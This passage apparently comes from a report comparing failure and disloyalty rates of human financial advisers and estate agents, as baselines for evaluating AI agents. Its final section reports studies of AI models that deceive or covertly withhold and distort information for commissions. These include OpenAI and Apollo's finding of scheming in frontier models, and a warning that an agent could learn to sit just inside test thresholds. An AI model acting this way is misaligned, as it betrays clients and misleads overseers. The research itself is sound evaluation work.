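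The Financial Services Council, an industry body, objected on these grounds. It argued that a reviewer should consult the client and the adviser before drawing firm conclusions about the advice, according to the law firm MinterEllison's note *ASIC reports on how large financial institutions manage conflicts of interest* (2018). The objection has some merit, but the law requires firms to keep records of how their advisers complied, and an adviser's recollection years later would not be neutral evidence either.

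Some files contain enough information to show that the advice was bad, even if missing paperwork is disregarded. In ASIC's review of the large institutions, one customer was 58 and had about $150,000 saved for retirement. The customer's existing insurance against loss of income cost $132 a year. The adviser recommended a new policy at $7,552 a year, although upgrading the old one to the same level of cover would have cost $2,658. He justified the expense by the need to protect the customer's family from debt, although the customer was single and had no children or debts.

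To separate such cases from poor record-keeping, ASIC sorted the failed files in its random sample by likely harm. It used simple rules for the worst group, the clients who were likely to be significantly worse off in retirement:

- In 14 files, the oldest member of the fund was at least 55 and the fund would start with $200,000 or less. Running costs would be too high for a fund of that size, and the client had little time left to build it up.
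- In 11 files, the oldest member was under 55 and borrowed money made up at least 65% of the fund's assets.
- One file combined an older client, a starting balance between $200,000 and $300,000, and debt above 60% of assets.

These 26 files are the 10% in the table. In another 47 files (19%), the client faced a higher risk of loss because all the money was to go into property. In the other 155 failures (62%), harm was unlikely or the file held too little information to tell.

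10% is probably too low an estimate of the rate of serious harm, because some clients in that last group may also have been badly hurt. The 2025 reviewers took a broader view of harm, and their 27 worst cases included funds with starting balances as high as $1.53 million that were not worth their cost. A rule based only on small balances would have missed those clients.

### Carelessness and disloyalty in the same file

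File reviews include a separate test of loyalty, which the American register lacks. In the 2025 results, the adviser had not put the client first in 24 of the 27 files with serious concerns about harm. ASIC attributes these failures mostly to the pursuit of revenue and to the firms' business models.

The figure is less striking because the other failed files often failed the loyalty test too. Across the whole sample, 51 advisers' files failed it, including 27 of the 35 that raised no serious concern about harm. That is a failure rate of 77%, compared with 89% for the files that did raise such a concern.

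One reason is that a careless adviser can fail the test without meaning to favour anyone. The reviewers at the large institutions asked what an adviser without a conflict of interest would have done. An adviser had not put a customer first if he told her to switch products, the file showed no benefit to her, and the switch earned money for his firm. He would fail whether he forgot to research her old fund or ignored it on purpose. The failure rate at those institutions was 75% on each of the three legal tests, and ASIC attributes the loyalty failures to the same deficiencies as the others.

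The individual cases in the 2025 review are easier to classify. Two advisers at an accounting business received clients from a property company. They gave each client general information about self-managed funds, the client agreed to buy a particular flat or house that had not yet been built, and the advisers then recommended a fund to pay for it. Reviewers had serious concerns about all four files and found that the advisers had put their own interests first. This is betrayal as defined here. Another adviser was what ASIC calls an "order-taker". Three of his clients already had a risky investment in mind, and he set up the funds they asked for without investigating whether they needed to take the risk. His failure is closer to error, although he presumably earned a fee each time.

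Patterns across many files can reveal a bias that no single file proves. At the large institutions, the firms' own products made up 21% of their advisers' approved lists but received 68% of the money customers invested. ASIC does not expect the two shares to match, since a firm's own product may be cheap or convenient. Still, honest mistakes alone would be unlikely to push so much money in one direction.

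The 2025 review also examined a common safeguard, checking advice before the client receives it. Records showed that firms had done this in 47 of the 100 files. Of these, 33 (70%) failed and 13 raised serious concerns about harm. Of the other 53 files, 29 (55%) failed. The checks probably did not make the advice worse. Firms may have checked the advisers who worried them most, and any advice that a checker stopped would not have reached the sample. But much bad advice still got through, so a company that plans to have employees approve an AI agent's recommendations should measure how many bad recommendations those employees catch.

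### Test clients in the United States and India

An audit study avoids missing paperwork because the researchers invent the client's circumstances. They know in advance which advice would be good, and they can send the same client to many advisers or change one detail at a time. Researchers have used similar undercover methods to study estate agents.

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different investment portfolios to American financial advisers. Some portfolios contained a mistake that was profitable for advisers, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others ran against the advisers' interests, such as those holding low-fee index funds, which buy the whole market and leave an adviser little to earn. Schoar has pointed out that many advisers live on the fees their customers generate.

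The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees. They did this even when the client already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio that was best left alone.

Failures are easier to count in Anagol, Cole and Sarkar's (2013) study of life insurance agents in India, *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, because one product was plainly worse than another. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance combines this protection with savings, at a much higher premium. The researchers calculated that a customer who bought term insurance and put the difference in premiums into a savings account could get more than six times as much value as from whole life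 insurance. Agents earned far more from whole life policies, partly because they received a percentage of the larger premium.

In 60 pilot visits, the test clients described needs that term insurance would meet, but agents recommended it in only 9% of the visits. With so few visits, the true share could be as high as about 18%, which would still be very poor. In the later experiments, agents recommended the inferior products 60% to 90% of the time, depending on what the test client said.

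Those experiments changed one thing at a time:

- **What the client needed and what she believed.** Test clients arrived with a need for one type of policy and a stated preference for the same type or the other. Agents responded as much to the preference as to the need, even when correcting the client would have earned them a larger commission.
- **Competition.** Agents gave better advice when the client mentioned that she had already spoken to another agent.
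- **Disclosure.** From 1 July 2010, Indian agents had to reveal their commissions on policies linked to the stock market. They became much less likely to recommend those policies and moved to whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose.
- **Knowledge.** Clients who seemed to know less about insurance were more likely to hear a recommendation for the wrong product.

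An audit of advice is only as reliable as the standard used to judge the advice. In a 2011 study for the European Commission, researchers sent test clients on about 1,200 visits to advisers in 27 countries and judged almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues point out that the researchers treated any recommendation of shares or mutual funds as too risky. Under standard financial theory, most savers should hold some shares, so much of the advice that failed may have been good.

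### Sincere belief or self-interest

An adviser who pushes an expensive fund on a test client may believe in it rather than be disloyal. The Canadian advisers whom Linnainmaa and colleagues studied bought expensive funds for themselves too. If one of them had advised a test client who held index funds, he would probably have sincerely recommended an actively managed fund. The American audit records which way the advice leaned, and that doesn't show whether the adviser believed in it.

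The Indian disclosure experiment separates the two better. The new rule changed what agents had to reveal, while the test clients' needs stayed the same. An agent who sincerely thought that a policy linked to the stock market was best for his client had no reason to stop recommending it. Many agents switched to a policy whose commission they could still hide, which is hard to explain by honest ignorance. However, the rule took effect for everybody at once, so another change in the market at about the same time could also explain the switch. In the published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) also conclude that agents seemed to focus on maximising customers' premiums, and therefore their own commissions.

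Agents' willingness to go along with a client's mistaken preference is harder to interpret. Anagol and colleagues think agents did this to secure the sale, since a smaller commission is better than none. Some agents may simply have been doing what the client asked, like the Australian adviser with the three risky funds.

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different countries, products and pay systems. Canadian fund advisers may well have been sincere while Indian insurance agents were not. In a base rate of misconduct, sincere but costly advice belongs with the borderline cases, and the Indian agents' move to hidden commissions counts as betrayal.

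### Why the register shows so much less failure

The 0.60% and 91% figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Some of the differences in what they measure widen the gap, while others narrow it.

The unit is one difference, since the register counts advisers per year and a file review counts pieces of advice. Putting both in the same unit makes the gap larger. In the 2025 review, 62% of the files failed, but at least 22 of the 27 advisers, or 81%, had a failed file. An adviser with several files has several chances to fail. Suppose that each adviser produces 20 files a year and that each file has an independent 10% chance of causing serious harm. The share of advisers with at least one harmful file in the year would be:

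1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

Harmful advice is concentrated, and ASIC traced its 27 worst files to a small subset of the advisers it reviewed. But if every adviser produces the same number of files and 10% of all files are harmful, at least 10% of advisers must have produced the harmful ones. That minimum is about 17 times the recorded rate.

The threshold for failure explains much more. An adviser fails a file review if his records do not prove that he complied, whereas most entries counted as misconduct on the American register require a payment, an official decision or the loss of a job. In the random Australian sample, changing the threshold from "did not show compliance" to "likely to be significantly worse off" reduces the rate from 91% to 10%. Even the second threshold is much easier to meet than the register's, because a client who is likely to be worse off has not necessarily won a settlement.

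Sampling adds to the gap. The register covers everything its members do, but the Australian reviewers chose files that involved either a decision that often goes wrong or a product that the adviser's own firm was selling. An adviser who does badly on those files may do much better when he helps a client with a budget or an ordinary investment.

Harmful advice can also go undetected. The typical member in the random sample was 48, so the cost of a bad fund might not become obvious for another 15 or 20 years, and many clients would never know what their old fund would have earned. Firms can also fail to report complaints. According to ASIC's *Financial advice update*, some wrongly thought they had to report only serious complaints or those involving compensation. Even if people discover only a third of cases, the American rate rises to about 1.8%, still far below 10%. Either people discover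 much less than a third of harmful advice, or the Australian files were much worse than ordinary American advice, or both. No published data on the same group of advisers would show how much each contributes to the gap.

### Turning these rates into yardsticks

The 62% from the 2025 review describes advisers whom a regulator already suspected, so it is unsuitable as a human base rate for setting an AI agent's limit. The review is more useful as a source of hard cases and as evidence of how harmful advice comes about.

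The random sample is much better suited to providing a human rate because its estimate applies to a defined task and population. The estimate is that 10% of clients were likely to be significantly worse off, with a range of about 7% to 15% from sampling error alone. That figure could serve as the human rate for an AI agent that advises people on whether to set up a self-managed fund in Australia, but not for one that rebalances ordinary retirement accounts. The advice also dates from 2016, before the new professional standards.

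The 91% would be a dangerous benchmark even for the same task. Software can easily write a full justification for every recommendation, so an AI agent could pass most of the paperwork tests that human advisers fail while giving advice that is no better. The rules for serious harm are harder to satisfy with paperwork because they depend on the client's age, the size of the fund and the amount of debt. But ASIC applied them only to files that had already failed, so a fair comparison would apply them to every file from both the human advisers and the AI agent. The developer should not train the agent on the thresholds, because it may learn to stay just within them, for example by recommending borrowing equal to 64% of a fund's assets.

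The loyalty figure needs even more caution. The 86% in the random sample is better treated as a measure of how often advisers could not prove their loyalty than as a rate of disloyalty. If a regulator read it as a rate of disloyalty, an AI agent could favour its developer in four cases out of five and still beat the benchmark.

A file review also leaves out everyone who acts without an adviser. *SMSF establishment advice under the microscope*, an article in the Australian trade publication ifa, gives an estimate that only about 25% of self-managed funds receive advice. Without an AI agent, many savers would realistically rely on their own judgement, and advisers' failure rates don't measure how well those savers would do alone.

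Audit studies allow the closest comparison between human and AI advisers, because a tester can give an AI agent the same client and the same facts that a human adviser heard. Randomly varying the client's beliefs or the agent's incentives can also expose disloyalty that would not show in a single recommendation. But an audit normally covers only the first meeting, before any money moves, so it cannot show whether an adviser would have corrected himself after seeing the client's documents, or how he would have managed her account over the next ten years.

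## Measuring whether property agents serve their clients

An estate agent can cost a client thousands of dollars without breaking any law. He might tell a seller to accept the first decent offer, which is sometimes good advice, and she will never find out what the next buyer would have paid. A buyer can't complain about a house that her agent never showed her. Complaints and file reviews depend on someone recognising bad advice, which is hard when each piece is only slightly bad. Economists have therefore looked for disloyalty across large numbers of sales, where a bias too small to prove in a single sale may show up as a lower average price or a longer wait.

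### Agents who sell their own homes

When estate agents sell their own homes, they have a strong incentive to get the best result. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, compared about 98,000 sales of single-family houses in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002, including 3,330 in which agents sold their own homes. If agents served their clients as well as they served themselves, similar houses should have sold on similar terms whether an agent or a client owned them.

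The agents had a financial reason to treat the two groups differently. A seller usually paid a 6% commission, which her agent and the buyer's agent split equally. Her agent gave about half of his 3% to his firm and kept about 1.5% of the price. On a $300,000 house, a price 3.7% higher is worth $11,100 to the seller but only about $167 to her agent. The agent also bears much of the cost of waiting, because he pays for advertising and spends time on viewings. If that costs him $200 a week, the figure Levitt and Syverson use as an illustration, another nine and a half days cost him about $270, so he is better off if she takes the lower price now.

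Agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than comparable houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. At the median price of $208,000, the difference was about $7,700. In the raw data, agents' homes sold for about 12% more than other homes on the same block, mostly because they were larger and newer. Adjusting for size cut the gap to 4.8%. Also adjusting for age, style, features and the wording of the advertisement, and comparing only houses on the same block, reduced it to 3.7%.

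Some sellers would accept less money for a quick sale, but losing 3.7% to save nine and a half days is a fair trade only for a seller who values her time at an interest rate of at least about 140% a year.

This method separates error from betrayal better than the American register of advisers does. An agent who misreads the market should misread it for his own house too, so honest incompetence should affect both groups of sales equally and cancel out. Unlike the Canadian fund advisers, who bought expensive funds for themselves too, the Chicago agents seem to have done better for themselves than for their clients. Some of the gap may come from agents working harder on their own sales, but an agent who gets a client a worse result to save himself work is also putting his own interests first.

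Levitt and Syverson expected the gap to be larger where clients knew less about the value of their homes, and tested this in three ways.

| Sales compared | Extra price for agents' own homes | Extra days on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks with very different styles of house | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| Blocks with some variety | 3.9% | 11.9 |
| Blocks with similar houses | 2.3% | 5.1 |
| Listed 1992 to 1995 | 4.9% | 15.2 |
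| Listed 1996 to 1999 | 3.2% | 8.0 |
| Listed 2000 to 2002 | 2.9% | 2.5 |
| Buyer had no agent | 5.2% | Not estimated |
| Buyer had an agent | 3.3% | Not estimated |

Sellers on a street of near-identical houses can learn what their own is worth from their neighbours' sales, and from the late 1990s sellers could also look up prices on the internet. The gap was smaller in both cases, as the theory predicts. But researchers are also most likely to miss differences in quality on blocks with very different houses, which could explain the larger gap there. The fall over time is harder to explain away, although the difference between the first and last periods is only just statistically significant.

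When the buyer had no agent, agents got a higher price for their own homes but not for their clients' homes. Levitt and Syverson think that agents took advantage of uninformed buyers only when they would keep the extra money themselves. An agent who sells a client's house to a buyer without an agent also collects both halves of the commission, which gives him a strong reason not to risk the sale by bargaining hard.

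### Whether agents simply own better homes

Agents might have better taste than their clients or look after their houses better, in ways that a database does not record. Levitt and Syverson shared this concern. The price gap had narrowed as they added information about the houses, and when they extended that trend to the differences they could not measure, they estimated a gap of 3.4%. When they compared agents' own homes with homes that the same agents had sold for clients, the agents' homes sold for 2.9% more and took 6.5 days longer to sell.

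They also argued that a more attractive house should sell faster, whereas agents' homes sold more slowly. Their own results weaken this argument. Houses whose advertisements mentioned granite sold for nearly 10% more than otherwise similar houses and took 12 days longer to sell, and advertisements for agents' homes mentioned granite more often than others on the same block. Houses with expensive finishes may take longer to find the right buyer.

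*Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018) tested the objection using agents' written descriptions of each listing. It gives the example of two three-bedroom, two-bathroom houses of about the same size, in the same part of a city, that sold within two weeks of each other at very different prices. One had a custom kitchen and an attractive pool, while the other needed cosmetic repairs and new pool plaster. They would look nearly identical in a database that records only size, location and rooms.

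Levitt and Syverson had controlled for about 60 words and phrases that they chose themselves. Liu and colleagues started with the 2,000 most common words in each city's listings, then used a statistical procedure to keep those that helped predict either the price or whether the agent owned the house, about 600 in each city. Including words that predict ownership matters because agents' listings for their own houses often mention small improvements, such as new paint or appliances. Individually, these words do little to predict the price, so a procedure that selected words only on that basis would discard them, even though together they may explain part of the agents' advantage.

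Without the descriptions, agents' own homes appeared to sell for 3.3% more in Atlanta and 4.1% more in Phoenix, close to the Chicago result. With the descriptions, the gap fell to 1.7% in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the premiums "dissipate" and attributes the earlier ones to missing information about the houses.

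"Dissipate" is a little strong for Phoenix. When houses were compared within smaller areas, the estimate was 1.7% in Atlanta and 1.5% in Phoenix, and only the Phoenix estimate was statistically significant. In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues kept only houses that were near an agent's own home and were listed by agents who had also sold a home of their own. The Phoenix gap was then no longer statistically significant for 2000 to 2003 or 2007 to 2009, but it remained significant in the boom between those periods and in the recovery afterwards.

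The adjustment might also remove too much. Suppose an agent repaints his own house before selling because he knows that paint pays for itself, but never suggests it to his clients, so their houses sell for less. A calculation that adjusts for new paint would attribute the price difference to the quality of the houses, even though part of it comes from poor service.

The results from Atlanta and Phoenix also don't settle what happened in Chicago in the 1990s. Liu and colleagues accept that agents almost certainly knew more than their clients when buyers had to visit an office to read a printed book of listings. But without the adjustment for descriptions, the gap in both cities grew over time, even as property websites made information easier to find. This does not fit well with the idea that the gap comes mainly from clients' ignorance.

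A reasonable estimate of the average loss on recent American sales is between zero and 1.7%. On a $300,000 house, 1.7% is $5,100, of which the agent would have received about $77. The 3.7% figure is better treated as a high estimate for one area in the 1990s.

### Homes that buyers' agents avoid

Buyers' agents face a larger temptation. For many years the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade association for estate agents, required sellers who used its members' shared databases to offer a commission to whichever agent brought the buyer. The buyer's agent was supposed to serve the buyer, but the seller set his pay. If the seller of a $300,000 house offered 2% instead of 2.5%, the buyer's agent and his firm lost $1,500, of which an agent who kept half of the commission lost $750. That is more than four times what the seller's agent in the Chicago example gained from a higher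 price. Guiding buyers away from such homes because they pay the agent less is called steering.

*Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) examined 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. Homes that offered the buyer's agent less than 2.5% were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer, with little difference in the final price. Buyers could not see the commission, so they had no reason of their own to avoid these homes.

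Barwick and colleagues tested two other explanations for why low-commission homes sell badly. The first is that the seller's agent, who often receives the same percentage as the buyer's agent, may put less work into a home that pays him badly. The researchers compared homes that the same agent listed in the same year, and that would pay him amounts within $500 of each other, but that offered different rates to the buyer's agent. The homes with lower rates were still less likely to sell. The second explanation is that sellers who bargain over commission may also be more willing to hold out for a high price. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for high asking prices and compared sales by the same seller.

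ConsumerAffairs' *Study finds real estate agents steer buyers away from low-commission homes* reported a much larger effect, saying that homes with the lowest commissions were "51% less likely to sell". The article was based on *Et Tu, Agent?* (Barry, Fried and Hatfield, 2025), which analysed about 264,000 listings on the property website Redfin from 34 large American markets in 2021 and early 2022. It found that the odds of selling within 120 days were 51% lower for these homes.

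Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a home with a 90% chance of selling has odds of 9 to 1. Cutting those odds by 51% leaves about 4.4 to 1, or a chance of about 82%, which makes the home roughly 9% less likely to sell. The table below applies the same conversion to each of the study's groups.

| Commission offered to the buyer's agent | Odds of selling within 120 days | Chance of selling, if it would otherwise be 90% | Time to sell |
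|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly below the local going rate | 22% lower | 88% | 16% longer |
| Further below it, but at least 2% | 33% lower | 86% | 17% longer |
| Under 2% | 51% lower | 82% | 33% longer |

Results from Atlanta show how much the choice of statistic matters. A typical home had an 11.6% chance of remaining unsold if the seller offered the going rate and a 16.8% chance if the seller offered slightly less. That is a 45% increase in the risk of not selling but only a 6% decrease in the chance of selling, close to the 5% decrease in Massachusetts.

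After the conversion, the studies still differ, but by less. According to an earlier version of the Massachusetts study, Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2015), *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle*, about a third of the homes did not sell. A 5% lower probability of sale therefore meant about 14% lower odds, still a smaller effect than any in the table. One likely reason is that low commissions were more common in Massachusetts. About 35% of the listings there counted as low, mostly at 2%, whereas only about 1% of listings in the newer study offered less than 2%. By 2021, 2% was the going rate in Boston.

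The newer study has some weaknesses. REX, a property brokerage where Fried used to work, commissioned the data, although the authors have published their data and code. The listing service Bright MLS concluded instead that homes with higher commissions sold more slowly. Barry and colleagues reply that its method assumed a straight-line relationship in markets where few homes offered less than the going rate, so homes at or above that rate largely determined the result. They also checked whether low-commission sellers overpriced their homes or were difficult to deal with. If anything, these sellers asked for slightly less, and their sales took no longer to complete once they had found a buyer.

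Industry groups deny that agents steer, arguing that agents owe buyers a fiduciary duty, depend on repeat business and referrals, and cannot hide homes that buyers can find online. Yet training scripts from two large brokerages, Coldwell Banker and Keller Williams, teach agents to warn sellers that buyers' agents will prefer to show homes with higher commissions. A seller's agent may exaggerate this danger to protect his own commission, but together with the sales data, the scripts make the industry's denial hard to accept.

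Both studies measure harm to sellers, but the agent who steers owes his loyalty to the buyer. She loses the difference between the home she bought and a better one she never saw, which sales records do not show. The records also do not show which sellers pay the usual commission because they fear steering. In their earlier version, Barwick and colleagues estimated that sellers who offered high rates paid an average of $4,455 more in commission in return for selling 20 days sooner. If every seller paid the usual commission, agents would have no low-commission homes to avoid and steering would seem to have disappeared, but the threat of it would still cost sellers money.

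These figures may not describe the American market today. A 2024 settlement by the National Association of Realtors bars sellers from advertising a commission for buyers' agents in the shared databases, though they can still offer one elsewhere. In McCombs School of Business' *Lowering Commissions Can Slow Home Sales*, Hatfield advises buyers to sign a contract that fixes their agent's pay before they look at houses. The contract could, for example, require the agent to refund anything the seller pays the agent above 2%. Steering may have survived the change. Leo Pareja, chief executive of the brokerage eXp Realty, wrote in RISMedia that some buyers' agents had booked viewings, asked what the seller would pay them and then cancelled.

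### An undercover investigation at Connells

Sales data cannot show why an agent preferred one buyer to another. In 2025, a BBC reporter worked undercover for six weeks at the Abingdon branch of Connells, one of Britain's largest estate agencies. She reported in *Dubious sales tactics at two leading estate agencies uncovered* that the branch manager favoured buyers who agreed to take out a mortgage or buy legal services through the firm, and that a board in the office listed these buyers as "Hot Buyers".

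One client, Julie Gallagher, was asking for offers over £300,000 for her house. Fifteen people came to an open viewing, and more wanted to see it. Three days later, the manager told her staff to arrange no more viewings. The house went to a buyer who had signed up for a mortgage through Connells. The branch did not follow up a missed call from a cash buyer who might have offered more. The mortgage was worth about £2,000 to the firm, and the manager put the value of the whole deal, including legal services and the sale of the buyer's own home, at up to £10,000.

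British estate agents typically charge 1.5% to 2% of the sale price, so raising the price by £10,000 would have earned the firm only £150 to £200. A bid would have had to be at least £100,000 higher to match the £2,000 from the mortgage. A better price for the client therefore mattered little to the firm's income, though this doesn't prove that the manager gave in to the conflict of interest.

Connells rejected the accusation. It said that the accepted offer was the highest, that the cash buyer had been undecided and that "no harm has been caused". It added that only two of the branch's 14 sales in those six weeks went to customers with an in-house mortgage. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how many of the unsuccessful bidders had also signed up. Two sales out of 14 would look like favouritism if one bidder in 20 had signed up, but not if half had.

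If the BBC's account is right, the branch betrayed its client by putting the firm's income ahead of her chance of a better price, but it may not have broken the law. British rules treat discriminating against buyers who refuse an in-house mortgage as an undesirable practice, but they may not cover an agent who quietly neglects a buyer. A single branch is also not enough to estimate a base rate, and the BBC chose Connells after hearing concerns from more than 20 financial and mortgage advisers, some of whom compete with estate agents' in-house services.

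The same investigation covered Purplebricks, an online agency. A former employee said the firm attracted sellers by overvaluing their homes, then paid staff commission for persuading them to reduce the price. A colleague told her that 18 reductions in a month could earn £900, or £50 each. Purplebricks denied overvaluing homes and said it no longer rewarded staff for price reductions. If the allegation is true, the agency deceived its own clients, so this would also be a betrayal.

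### Deceiving buyers on the seller's behalf

In the Australian state of Victoria, agents often sell homes at auction. Some of them underquote, which means advertising a price well below what they expect the home to fetch. This draws more people to the auction, and the extra competition may push up the final price. Buyers waste time and money on homes they could never afford.

According to Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Melbourne's outer north targeted in biggest underquoting auction sweep* (2026), the regulator's taskforce had received close to 6,000 reports of suspected underquoting since late 2022, more than a third of them from other estate agents. In April 2026, inspectors were monitoring 100 auction campaigns in the City of Whittlesea, on the edge of Melbourne, after complaints there surged. The regulator had also found that some agents ignored the most similar properties when estimating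 prices, and it had begun legal action against several agents.

The 6,000 reports do not give a failure rate, because they are suspicions, several may concern the same auction, and the regulator does not compare them with the number of homes for sale. Agents who report their rivals probably recognise underquoting better than most buyers do, but they have a commercial interest in getting those rivals into trouble.

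Even a perfect count of underquoting would mostly measure deception of buyers rather than betrayal of clients. The agent's client is the seller, who may well gain from the deception. The agent would betray her by also misleading her about the value of her home, for instance to persuade her to accept a low bid and finish the job quickly. Buyers can see underquoting when the bidding passes the advertised price, but a seller has no similar way to notice that her agent has served her badly. Complaints about estate agents may therefore be a better measure of how they treat the other side than of how loyal they are to their clients.

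Measures of an AI agent's misconduct need the same distinction. If the agent lies to buyers to raise the price of its user's house, it has been loyal to the user, and the sale would count as a success if only betrayal were measured. Anyone setting limits for the agent should record deceit of other people separately and not let loyalty to the user offset it.

### An average loss with no list of offenders

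Comparing agents' own homes with their clients' homes gives an average loss per transaction, but not the number of disloyal agents. If the average loss on a $300,000 house is 1.7%, every client may have lost $5,100, or one client in ten may have lost $51,000 while the other nine lost nothing. If a sale counts as a failure when the client loses more than 5%, the failure rate is zero in the first case and 10% in the second.

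The average measures money, so it can't be compared with the 0.60% a year for American advisers, which counts people. To use the property figure as a benchmark, a tester would have to measure an AI agent's loss per sale. The AI agent has no house of its own to sell for comparison, but the tester could repeat a sale with different incentives, as in an audit study.

A small, steady bias may be a particular danger with AI agents, because a single system could handle thousands of sales in the same way. If it cost every seller 1%, each sale would look normal and a count of failures might not reveal the problem. This is a good reason to limit the average loss as well as the number of failures. But an average can hide rare, large losses. If an agent lost the full value of one $300,000 house in every 1,000 sales and lost nothing on the others, its average loss would be only $300 per sale.

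Whether an AI agent would do better than human agents also depends on why agents' own homes sell for more. The main Phoenix estimate suggests that human agents cost their clients an average of 1.7%. If that is right, an AI agent that cost sellers an average of 1% would do better. But if agents' homes sell for more only because they are better houses, human agents cost their clients nothing by this measure, and the same AI agent would do worse.

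## Measuring an AI agent's failures on comparable terms

The AI agent that costs sellers 1% is imaginary. To get a real figure, testers have to give an agent work, watch what it does, and count its failures in a way that also makes sense for people. The job has five steps:

1. Fix the task, and choose the humans to compare the agent with.
2. Define error and betrayal as things an observer can see.
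3. Choose the unit of exposure.
4. Decide whether to test the agent in ordinary conditions or to provoke it.
5. Where possible, put human agents through the same scenarios.

Researchers have taken some of these steps for dozens of AI models, mostly models that give advice or pick products in a simulation. An AI agent that controls a client's real account for a year is much harder to study, so comparisons often have to rely on figures for advice.

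### The task, the comparator and the unit

A test needs a narrower task than "managing retirement savings". Deciding what share of a client's savings to hold in stocks is about right, because the tester can give a person and an AI model the same client's details and compare the percentages they choose.

The best comparator is whatever the client would rely on without the AI agent. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) examines advice from large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and uses three comparators. The first is what survey respondents do with their savings, which suits a client who would otherwise decide alone. The second is the best possible plan under a mathematical model of lifetime saving and investing. Human advisers would fall short of that plan too, so the AI could fall short of it without being worse than they are. The third is the advice a language model gives when researchers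 describe the client fully and in a standard form, which helps to distinguish weak advice from the effects of a poor description of the client. A comparison with human advisers would need a fourth comparator, the advice of advisers who had seen the same clients.

Testers also have to decide whose failures they are counting. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, simulated a wealth manager who passes a client's instructions to an AI system. They corrupted the instructions in different ways and then had software carry them out perfectly. Leaving out the client's debts and other liabilities left two portfolios without enough ready cash. Leaving out the manager's own terms led to two breaches of the manager's capacity, and misstating how much weight to give each side's interests changed four more decisions. All eight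 cases count toward the failure rate of the whole service, but not toward a rate for the AI agent alone, because the software made no mistakes. The human figures mostly describe whole services, since a client who complains about an adviser rarely knows whether the adviser or the back office was at fault.

Test results usually come as failures per trial, whereas clients experience failures over months and years. Suppose that an agent makes 20 decisions a year for each client and fails in one decision out of 1,000. If the failures strike at random, the share of clients who suffer at least one in a year is:

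1 − 0.999^20 = 2.0%

However, software may not fail at random. If a certain kind of client triggers the failure every time, only 0.1% of clients suffer, but each of them suffers 20 times, so a tester needs to record which clients the agent failed as well as how many trials went wrong.

### Failures that an observer can see

Some errors are easy to define. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has published reliability criteria for AI financial products that a tester could turn into checks. A product should get compound interest, rounding and currency conversion right, not invent account information, and give reasonably similar answers to similar questions. It should also stop building on a mistake once someone points it out. Two testers would probably agree on the result of each check.

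Advice is harder to grade because competent advisers disagree. Nobody can prove that a client should hold 55% of her savings in stocks instead of 60%. Researchers have dealt with this by changing one fact about a client and measuring how much the advice changes, which does not require knowing the right answer.

Betrayal is even harder to measure if a tester tries to establish what an AI model intended, so researchers look for behaviour that has no honest explanation. *The Point of No Return* (2026) simulates an AI adviser that recommends one investment each month to an investor, who either follows the advice or pays for a second opinion. The adviser's choice counts as deceptive only if it recommends the product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility, because no client could want that product. This definition misses milder betrayals, such as recommending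 a fund that charges 1.2% when a similar one charges 0.2%. The instructions also told the model that it was self-interested and should maximise its commissions, so its failure rate would be comparable to that of human advisers whose employers had told them to put the client second.

Evaluators can also test AI agents for deceit. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the AI company OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task, and found them in several leading models. They compared the problem to a trader who breaks the rules, hides the evidence, and may look more compliant than an honest colleague with lower profits.

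A model that misreads a list of funds might pick the worst one, and the mistake can look like disloyalty. Running the same scenario again without the incentive separates the two. If an agent picks the bad fund in 3% of trials when nobody earns a commission and in 30% when its maker earns one, about 27 points of the failure rate come from the incentive and the other 3 from error. The Indian insurance study used similar logic, measuring how insurance agents responded to a change in what they had to disclose.

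### Errors in AI financial advice

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models give the same person consistent advice. It used a survey that asked American households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Households chose from four answers, and 41% chose a different one the second time. The researchers built profiles of 800 of the households and asked seven current models from five companies what share of each household's savings should be in stocks. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping every other fact the same.

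Across all the households, the recommended share in stocks moved by an average of 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. For the woman with $400,000, that would move $96,000 to $140,000 into or out of stocks because she ticked a different box. Repeating an identical question moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models' randomness explains little of the change.

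Some of the movement is legitimate, because a person who really has become more cautious should get more cautious advice. To work out how much to trust a changed answer, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for noisy measurements:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Here ρ is the correlation between people's answers in the two years, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income predict. The result, λ, is the weight to give a new answer. If a client's answer moves by one level, the best estimate of her real attitude moves by only a third of a level. This discounting would have cut the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3, assuming that each model's response to an answer labelled "very reliable" reflects that model's standard for how advice should depend on attitude.

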